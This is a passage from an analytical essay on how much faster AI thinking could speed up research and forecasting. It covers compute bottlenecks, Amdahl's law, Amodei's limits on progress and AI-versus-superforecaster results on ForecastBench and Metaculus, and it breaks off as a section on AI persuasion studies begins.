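The loss and the gain are equal only when σ is one. When σ is above one, fast staff help more than slow staff hurt, so Greenblatt's inference would be too cautious. When σ is below one, a company could lose a lot from slow staff and still gain very little from fast ones.

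Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, which measures how easily computing and labor substitute for each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. If research depends on the total amount of computing, they readily substituted computing for labor, and σ is estimated at 2.58. But the cost of an experiment near the size of the largest models rose faster than wages. If research depends on the number of such experiments, the companies kept paying for them instead of substituting labor, and the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

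So the same data support either the top or the bottom row of the table, depending on how researchers use computing. There are also only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They also counted employees, and 50 employees are not the same as one who thinks 50 times faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

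Greenblatt and Lifland argue for expecting symmetry even without good data. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have just as much computing power. These aliens could run the same thought experiment, and their jump to a faster workforce would be the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, which most people agree is large. Unless people have evidence that returns to speed fall off at exactly human speed, they should expect to gain about as much from their own next jump.

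The aliens do show that human speed has no special status. But if experiments are necessary and computing is fixed, such jumps can't keep giving tenfold gains forever, and the thought experiment doesn't show which jump will fall short. People also have some evidence about where they stand. NormalCorp has 2,500 H100-years for each year of a researcher's work and AutomatedCorp has one, so its staff would have to be far choosier about what to test.

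SlowCorp has another handicap, one that has no equivalent when researchers are sped up. Its 800 employees inherit methods designed for companies with many more people per chip, and a week is too short to replace them. A world where researchers had always been slow would have automated more of its experiments and shortened its training runs. Greenblatt concedes that a one-week deadline is harsher than a comparison between one year and 50, and suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks.

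In the Bankless debate, Kokotajlo said that a company whose staff think 30 times faster, with the same chips, is like an ordinary company with a thirtieth of the chips whose whole history runs at 30 times the speed. His group asked researchers at AI companies how much a shortage of computing power would slow them down. If having a thirtieth of the chips would make their work five times slower, a company with the faster staff would progress six times as fast (30 divided by five). If it would make their work 30 times slower, the company would gain nothing from faster staff.

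Researchers can answer this question more reliably than Greenblatt's, because some of them have worked with fewer chips, while none has thought 30 times faster. Their answers are still opinions, which Kokotajlo's group combined with other methods to estimate that AIs slightly better at research than the best people would make AI research about 25 times faster. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much staff and computing each team gets. A cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

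### Thinking without new information

The most serious objection to the opposing position is that more thinking soon stops helping without new information. Someone who spent a thousand years thinking about how a coin landed in a locked room would still put the odds of heads at 50%. Similarly, once the dairy owner had read every document and considered every reasonable offer in her preparations, she could learn more only from the buyer.

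The time chamber has this problem in an extreme form. A researcher inside may have to wait up to a year to send the one email needed to finish a project, and a group can spend months on a mistake that an outsider would notice in minutes. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* argues that sceptics are wrong to imagine a fast AI shut inside the chamber, because it could stay connected to the world. At 365 times human speed, a web page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes, and the AI could work on something else in the meantime.

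Connecting an AI to a source of information helps only if somebody already has the information it needs. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss travel-booking programs alongside self-driving cars. Developers of both must wait for real failures to learn from, and the public may not want to be test subjects.

AI Futures Project replies that a better learner needs fewer failures. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, whereas self-driving cars took decades, so the delay must come partly from how poorly the machines learned from each mile. But the teenagers may have been drawing on skills they already had. A commenter who teaches people to ride motorcycles suspected this of students, who steer correctly without instruction even though they must briefly turn the handlebars the "wrong" way. Learning more from each example is also a different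 ability from thinking fast, though speed helps if the learner can go over the same drive a hundred times before the next one and notice something new.

Most people don't use all the information they have, so there is often something new to notice. The ordinary dairy owner had the clause about unsold cheese in front of her but ran out of time that evening. Doctors don't have time to read their patients' full records, and few voters read a party's whole programme. The superforecasters did better than the pundits using mostly news that anyone could have read.

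Speed helps with unused information only when it went unused for lack of time. The dairy owner would have read her emails if she had had time. The pundits had years to study their past errors, and a pundit who prefers not to look at them would not start just because he could do it ten times faster.

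## The middle position that slower steps limit what speed can do

The middle position is that speed helps with almost any kind of thinking, but the slower work around that thinking soon limits overall progress. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took this view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Amodei doubts both that such a country would transform the world within days and that it would change very little. He compares intelligence to the pilots of an air force, which gains little from hiring more once it has run out of planes.

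### What a fast mind has to wait for

Amodei lists five things that limit a fast mind. One is the pace of the outside world. A scientist's intelligence doesn't make cells divide faster, and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last. Another is missing data, as in particle physics, where researchers have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.

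Some systems are also too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. People and institutions also impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for testing drugs. The last limit is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and some processes, such as stirring a pudding, cannot be reversed.

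Amodei expects these slow steps to limit what intelligence can do at first, and expects greater intelligence to gradually make it possible to work around most of them, though never around physical law. For example, biologists might learn to use cells in a dish to answer questions that now require live animals, and physicists might get a bigger accelerator sooner.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made an older and more sceptical version of the argument in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. Thinkism is his word for the belief that a clever enough mind can solve problems by thought alone. He was answering a forecast in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding in a few hours, orders some proteins from laboratories and has working nanotechnology two days later. Kelly replied that nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything published,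 because the necessary measurements don't exist yet. He argued that without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles, and that even a simulated cell must be checked against a real one, whose processes can't be sped up to match the simulation.

Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science, so he and Amodei differ mostly over how much. Part of the forecast he rejected has since come close to happening. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of many proteins in minutes, while laboratories often needed months to measure one. But AlphaFold could replace this slow step only after being trained on more than a hundred thousand shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades.

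### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have a formula for how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. It goes back to Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped.

Let *p* be the share of a project's time that gets faster, and *s* the factor by which it does. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *p*, and the faster part now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speed-up:

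*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a ten-month project consists of seven months of thinking and three months of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 30 times faster gets through the thinking in about a week. The project then takes three months and a week, which makes it about 3.1 times faster. An infinitely fast AI would save only that remaining week, so faster thinking can't make the project more than about 3.3 times faster.

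The table gives the overall speed-up for different projects.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10× faster | Thinking 30× faster | Thinking 100× faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 23 | 50 | 100 |

Estimates of how much of research is thinking are rough and depend on what counts as thinking. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests perhaps 90% for pure mathematics. For biomedicine, Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, uses 5% as an illustration, but that covers only reading the literature and forming hypotheses, and leaves out the thinking involved in designing experiments and analysing results. Even so, much of the time is spent on other things. Blekhman notes that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and that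 breeding mice with the right genes takes many months.

A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* expected mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times faster if there were a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running 1,000 times faster. If a tenth of the work stayed at its current speed, a single project could speed up at most tenfold. Duraisamy's 90% and the commenter's 1,000 can both be right only if the copies also take over the remaining tenth or can do without it.

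### What the law leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that faster thinking leaves the waiting unchanged. But suppose the AI in the ten-month project used some of its time to plan better, and found a set of experiments that needed only half the waiting. This would save far more time than making the AI infinitely fast. The project would take a month and a half plus a week, making it about 5.8 times faster than originally.

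The *AI 2027* group made the same point about AI research. If researchers spend half their time running experiments and AI doesn't speed up that half, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to a factor of two, but the group argued that an AI that chose much better experiments could exceed that limit. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* responds that research involves too many kinds of work, from cleaning data to testing safety, for good choices in one to make up for delays in all the others. The group's forecast assumed speed-ups as high as 2,000-fold, which would leave almost no time for slow steps.

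In the comments, the essay's author conceded that this objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding, because the forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" was meant to do nearly everything a human researcher does. Such an AI would still need computing power for experiments, which the researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) expected to be a bottleneck.

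Waits can also overlap. A laboratory that waits three months for one result can wait for fifty in the same three months. Each project still takes at least that long, but the laboratory may learn up to fifty times as much if it has the equipment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an imaginary search, limited by equipment, for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose ten thousand candidates and use simulations to narrow them to forty. The programme picks six to make, but the instruments have time for only two. The instruments would still have had time for only two if the agents had proposed a million.

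Better thinking would help to pick the right two, and DeBardeleben accepts that AI could also reduce the work of choosing and checking. The limit, on this account, is that a model can't use a measurement nobody has made. That is true, but a model can sometimes predict the measurement well enough to make it unnecessary.

### Batteries and lifespans

Engineers normally find out how long a battery lasts by charging and discharging it until it fails. In 2020, a team looking for a way to charge batteries quickly without wearing them out had 224 charging methods to compare. An exhaustive search would have taken more than 500 days, but the team needed only 16 days to find methods that made batteries last.

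After studying a few batteries that ran until they failed, their program could predict how long a battery would last from its first 100 charging cycles, according to Stanford University, so each test took less time. It also learned from each round which methods to try next, so the team tested fewer of them. The program saved time because a battery shows early signs of how long it will last, not because the program made batteries charge faster.

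Human ageing is a much harder case. Amodei suggests that AI-assisted biology might double the human lifespan, to about 150 years, within five to ten years of the arrival of his country of geniuses. He admits in a footnote that we might not know by then whether it had worked. The only direct proof would be people living that long. He thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that would show within months whether a treatment was slowing the process.

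A biomarker would give an early sign of how long people will live, as the first 100 cycles did for batteries. But the engineers could run a few batteries until they failed before trusting the early signs, and nobody has lived to 150. Researchers could check the biomarker against people who died at ordinary ages, but a new drug might improve the biomarker without lengthening anyone's life. An early sign can replace a long wait only if the final outcome has already been observed in similar enough cases.

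Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, that AI "cannot accelerate biological time". A breeder who wants to know whether a crop survives drought has to grow it for at least a season, in several climates. Tomašev and colleagues would use simulations to decide what to test, but not to replace testing. They also describe how better thinking could slow a trial down. If AI finds drugs that suit smaller and smaller groups of patients, each trial will have fewer possible volunteers and may take longer to fill.

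### Amodei's tenfold estimate

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. Kapoor and colleagues cite this forecast as an example of a view that often ignores bottlenecks, although Amodei's essay lists five.

Amodei's forecast amounts to roughly a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, speeding up everything except the waiting could make biology ten times faster only if waiting took up no more than a tenth of the time. Few biologists would say they wait that little, so the forecast depends heavily on AI also shortening the waits or overlapping them.

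He argues that a few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as better microscopes and the gene-editing method CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments. Some could have come sooner. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be adapted for general gene editing.

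This is good evidence that more talent would help, but CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks. Part of the delay was laboratory work, since biologists first confirmed by experiment in 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses.

Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments have to be repeated and improved several times. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, since many projects can run side by side. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives another reason to expect years rather than months: each new insight determines the next stage of work, so extra AI agents can't start on later stages early. In Liang's model, though, the insights have to come from people, while the AI geniuses Amodei imagines would have their own.

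Clinical trials may be slow partly because the drugs are weak. A trial needs many patients to show that a cancer drug adds a few months of life, but far fewer to show that it cures most patients. Amodei points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He thinks a drug that worked very well could get through in about a year.

AI-designed drugs haven't shown this yet. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) treated the first patient in a Phase III trial of a drug for lung scarring that it had developed with generative AI. Phase III is the last large test before approval, and the company describes this trial as the world's first for a drug of this kind.

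People can remove some delays without faster thinking. Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own facility for testing drugs on mice, got its procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

### Where the predictions differ

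If thinking in the ten-month project became 60 times faster instead of 30, the project would finish three or four days sooner. Opponents of the middle position would expect a larger gain, because they think the extra thinking would also produce a better plan. Those who hold the middle position expect gains from speed to level off until somebody shortens a slow step, and they expect fields with little waiting to advance first.

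There are signs of this in mathematics. For a problem about networks, mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known solution in each of 126 cases. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in 80 of those cases between January and early October 2026. Computers can search for these networks and check them. The records came as AI research tools spread, but the count doesn't prove that AI caused them.

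The middle position can imply much slower change across the whole economy than the opposing position does. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which every task is necessary, so even infinite output from some tasks leaves total output limited by the rest. They estimate, in preliminary figures, that annual growth would reach only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Harm may come sooner because, as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an attacker can do great damage by breaking a single link, such as the financial system.

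The middle position and the normal-technology position differ when AI competes with people who have good tools. Suppose a human team used AI to cut its seven months of thinking to one, and the project also required three months of waiting for experiments. The team would finish in four months, less than a month behind an AI working alone, which would have to wait for the same experiments. Without the experiments, the team would take a month and the AI a week. The middle position therefore expects people to keep up best in work that has to wait for slow steps such as experiments, and to fall behind in work that happens entirely on a computer, even if that work is far less narrow and well specified than chess. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that few customers would mind waiting the extra three weeks.

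## Whether skilled forecasters are already near the limit

Forecasting is a good test of these positions because we can check a forecast after the event. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams on geopolitical events, while Alexander doubts that such teams have reached the limit. To judge between them, we need to know how wrong the best forecasters are and how much of their error is avoidable.

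### The Brier score and irreducible error

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.4² = 0.16 if it happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

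Any single score depends partly on luck, so it is better to look at the average over many similar events. Suppose each event has a true chance π, given the available information, and the forecaster says *q*. The event happens with chance π and costs the forecaster (1 − *q*)². Otherwise it costs *q*². On average:

expected score = π(1 − *q*)² + (1 − π)*q*²

This multiplies out to π − 2π*q* + *q*², which is the same as:

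expected score = π(1 − π) + (*q* − π)²

The first term, the irreducible error, doesn't contain *q*, so the forecast can't change it. It is largest when the event has an even chance and zero when the outcome is certain. The second term is the avoidable error, which is zero when the forecaster gives the event's true probability.

If the true chance is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. Thinking longer about the same information could improve that score by at most 0.01.

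Suppose a better-informed forecaster can sort these events into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 50% chance. The irreducible error is 0.09 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, an average of 0.17. The new information has lowered the irreducible error by 0.04, which is four times the reduction in error from the thousand years of thought. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new information can do this, but it means speed could help too, because a system that reads a thousand documents in an hour may find the one that separates the 90% cases from the 50% cases.

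Nobody can observe π. A team that averages 0.083 might be forecasting perfectly on events that each have a 9% chance of happening, or badly on events that a better-informed person would have found obvious, and we can't tell which from its score alone. If somebody else reliably scores lower on the same questions, at least the difference between their scores was avoidable error.

### How predictable events are

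Philip Tetlock's early results made political events look almost unpredictable. He collected checkable predictions from experts and waited to see which came true (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). His 2005 book reported that specialists did barely better than random guessing. The superforecasters he and Dan Gardner described ten years later did much better.

Other predictions have improved very little with better methods. In the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in 2020, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables about some 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to the age of nine. The teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. For grades and material hardship, the best entries had squared errors about 20% lower than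 guessing the average for everyone. For the other outcomes, the errors were only about 5% lower. A simple formula with four variables did nearly as well as the best machine learning.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that forecasting needs little calculation. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions a list they compiled of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime. Most of these still rely on simple formulas. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because complex models are harder to test before use. The Fragile Families results suggest that complex models may not be much more accurate anyway.

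However, the teams all worked from the same fixed file, and a forecaster who can look for news is in a better position. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared prices taken ten days apart on forecasting platforms, most of them prediction markets, where the price of a bet on an event serves as a probability. Across 3,175 questions, ten days of news lowered the average Brier score of the prices from 0.0843 to 0.0767, removing about 9% of the error.

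Crowds of forecasters seem to have little to gain from simply adjusting their numbers. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds had forecast, though forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased. But a crowd can be well calibrated without being near the limit. In the example above, a crowd that answered 70% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.21 instead of 0.17.

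Skilled forecasters have plainly fallen short in predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of developments and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better. Alexander gives an example from the summer of 2026, when top forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year at only 5%. AI then solved one. A single surprise proves little, since things with a 5% chance do happen, but a good forecaster should notice and correct for errors in the same direction year after year. AI forecasters also underestimated AI progress, despite their speed.

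### AI and superforecasters on ForecastBench

Tetlock is now president of a research group that runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The rest are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and more often need judgement about one-off events.

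ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them to an index, 100 × (1 − √score). The table shows the index figures Harford gave in autumn 2026, with the Brier scores they imply.

| Forecaster | Index | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
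| Language models with no special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Always answering 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

AI caught up with superforecasters quickly. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, still found superforecasters modestly ahead. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from them. Cassi's system, the best of these, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. The others had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

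AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them in preliminary results by July. These questions suit computers well because a good answer often comes from looking up a long series of numbers and seeing how much it usually changes. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, scoring 76.6 to their 75.6 in Dominus's figures for August.

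The human data in this comparison are weak. The superforecasters' score comes from 39 people who made their forecasts once, in July 2024. By August 2026, only 57 of their market questions had resolved, whereas some AI systems had answered more than 3,000, all of them different from the human ones. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts statistically for differences in difficulty, but warns that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. The index can also change when the forecasts don't. Dominus calculated that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months because the pool of questions had become harder.

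Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while in practice they discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is strongest for teams. ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, so individual errors partly cancel out, as they would in a team, but it loses the benefit of one person pointing out something the others missed.

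Another worry is that a model could score well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying good market prices, without forecasting anything. Forecasters can see a market price for each of these questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

Dominus therefore checked who could beat the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. On their 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100, a lead of 0.017 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.035). Cassi's lead, on other questions, was 0.022 (0.006 to 0.040). If these leads are real, market prices contain some avoidable error, but how much remains in the best forecasts is still unknown.

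Stories about trading profits would imply much more room for improvement. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a company founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Even if the story is true, we would expect to hear from the winners and not from the many people whose systems lost money. The profits might also have come from reacting quickly to news, as in the London share races, rather than from better forecasts.

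### AI and professional teams on Metaculus

The Metaculus tournaments are closer to the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. In the spring of 2026, ten professional forecasters with excellent records answered 99 questions about events in the following weeks and months. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. They competed against a team of ten AI bots selected for their performance on other questions. A new question opened for the bots every two hours, and they had 90 minutes to answer it without seeing the professionals' forecasts.

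Metaculus compares the teams with a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots receive

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate. The last column of the table illustrates each average by showing the chance the bots would have given to an event that happened if the professionals had given it 70%. The summer 2026 result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

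| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Equivalent to 70% from the professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significant (p = 0.935) | 69.8% |

The professionals had a large lead in mid-2025 and almost none a year later. The spring interval spans the equivalent of 67% to 72%. Neither side could have been far ahead on such questions.

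In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on questions that asked for a number. Metaculus warns against reading much into these differences, since there were only nine multiple-choice questions. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

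In late August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches because tournaments like the Cup are less strict than the contests between teams. De Neufville is a skilled forecaster who works with Preseen, which builds one of the leading bots.

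Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has caught up with the best teams but has not meaningfully outperformed them. But a tie doesn't show that both sides have reached the limit. The bots' small gain between spring and summer was well within the range of chance. If the bots stay level with the professionals over the next few tournaments while the models behind them keep improving, the limit is probably close. If the bots pull ahead, the professionals had room to improve all along.

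### What is known about geopolitical questions

Most of this evidence isn't about geopolitics. The spring tournament's questions covered 17 subjects, including car deliveries, sport and cryptocurrency, and Metaculus did not score the geopolitical ones separately. The margin of error for all 99 questions was less than four points either way. If 20 of them had been geopolitical, the margin for a separate score would have been about eight points, which is too wide to tell a tie from a clear win.

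ForecastBench groups questions by source, and its market questions can be about almost anything. Good Judgment cites two, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients usually ask about new political situations with few precedents. In its own work, Good Judgment hasn't found that language models equal superforecasters, though it calls the sample small.

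Narayanan and Kapoor use elections as their example, and election forecasts provide some evidence about how much room for improvement is left. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters with Polymarket, a large prediction market, on 16 American races, using forecasts from the day before the vote. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101 (lower is better), assuming the Democrat would win an undecided race in Alaska. A Republican win there would have widened the gap.

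The sixteen races provide less evidence than their number suggests, because races on the same day tend to move together. One correct hunch about the national mood could have produced most of the superforecasters' lead over the market. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance, compared with 43% in the market. The Democrat won, and this race alone accounts for well over a third of the lead. Most of the rest comes from Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, where the superforecasters were also more confident than the market in Democrats who won. The comparison includes no AI forecasts.

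Governments also ask conditional questions, which are harder to score. A minister may want to know whether a rival would negotiate if sanctions were imposed, but if the ministry never imposes them, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in tests about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts at the institute behind ForecastBench thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, and were preparing a new test.

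### Whether more thinking or more reading helps

In spring, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots, in which one bot used a model's standard setting and the other gave the same model more reasoning. The bot with more reasoning did better in all eight pairs. If extra reasoning made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 256 tries, though the evidence is a little weaker than that because all the pairs answered the same questions. The result suggests that forecasting benefits from more than a minimal amount of computation.

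Extra reasoning improved GPT-5.1's score by 6.8 points, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 2.7 and GPT-5.2's by 2.2. A forecaster would gain roughly 6.8 points by giving 75% instead of 70% to everything that happened. The results show that forecasting takes more thought than averaging some polls, but each pair compares only two settings, so we can't tell where the gains level off. The extra reasoning might help a model weigh evidence or notice a detail in a question's rules, which takes time even though it differs from the long searches of chess.

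Combining several forecasts helps too, for a reason the Brier score makes clear. Imagine forecasters who are equally good and whose errors have no consistent direction. If each has an average avoidable error of *v*, and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the avoidable error of their average is

*v* × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*M*)

where *M* is the number of forecasters. Their separate mistakes cancel, but the mistakes they share remain however many forecasters join. Four forecasters get three-quarters of the possible gain and ten get nine-tenths. Running another thousand copies of the same model would therefore add very little, and no amount of averaging touches the irreducible error.

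The spring tournament fits this pattern. Against the professionals, the best bot alone scored −4.5, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with no clear difference by team size. Larger teams did worse because they had to include weaker bots. Wilson reports that in summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, compared with −0.26 for a team of the top ten.

The value of searching is less clear. Metaculus ran 11 bots that used the same older model, DeepSeek-R1, but had different ways of finding information, including one that did no research. Most of the differences in performance were small enough to be due to chance, and even the bot without research was not clearly worse than the ones with the best search tools. A weak model may not be able to make good use of the articles it finds. In a survey after the tournament, bot makers still named research quality as a bottleneck.

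The right piece of information can greatly improve a forecast. ForecastBench runs some of its own models on the same market questions with and without the market price. Dominus calculates that the typical index rose from 51.5 without the price, hardly better than answering 50% every time, to 68.1 with it. That corresponds to a fall in the Brier score from about 0.24 to 0.10, a far larger improvement than any from thinking longer in these tests. The price already reflects many people's research, and the models would have scored 70.9 if they had copied it exactly.

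The same dependence can hold AI back. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on decisions by the US central bank, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. Its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before one cut in interest rates, superforecasters were 100% sure while the market was in the low 90s. The extra confidence improved their score very little, because a 92% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with their perfect score of 0.

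Fast reading may matter most where no market price exists and the facts are scattered. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage in forecasting is speed, and estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results published in Amharic by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. De Neufville argues that people often use judgement because the full analysis would take too long. A system fast enough to do the analysis needs less judgement.

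Speed also lets people ask more questions. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander. If ten yes-or-no factors might affect a policy, there are 1,024 combinations to forecast. No team of people would work through them all, but an AI could, at a somewhat higher cost. Nobody has yet shown that the combined answers are any good. If they are, AI could be more useful than a team of equally accurate people.

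### People who forecast with AI

Neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus tournaments compare AI alone with people who use the same AI. The superforecasters in ForecastBench made their forecasts in 2024, when models were much weaker. The Metaculus professionals could not see the opposing bots' answers, and the results don't show which of them consulted other AI systems. Some probably did, since de Neufville reports that top forecasters use AI to find information and add to their own analysis. Good Judgment uses it too, but always keeps people involved in its work for clients.

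A fair test would give the same questions to an AI, a team of professionals without it, and a similar team with it. If the team with the AI had a lower (better) Brier score than the AI alone, people would still be reducing the AI's error. An easier first step would be to average the forecasts the professionals and bots have already made. The two did well on different questions in spring, so their errors may differ enough for the average to beat both.

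## Whether faster writing makes AI more persuasive

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against their own self-interest. They argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that people can control advanced AI far more easily if "superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern".

A conversation about politics doesn't require long calculations or replies within a quarter of a second. If speed helps a persuader, it is probably because a faster writer can say more before the other person loses interest.

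### A contest with debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest comparison so far of AI with skilled persuaders. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A program matched them at random with a person or a leading AI model, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is the difference between their group's final ratings and the control group's.

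| Human persuaders | Preparation | Pay | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
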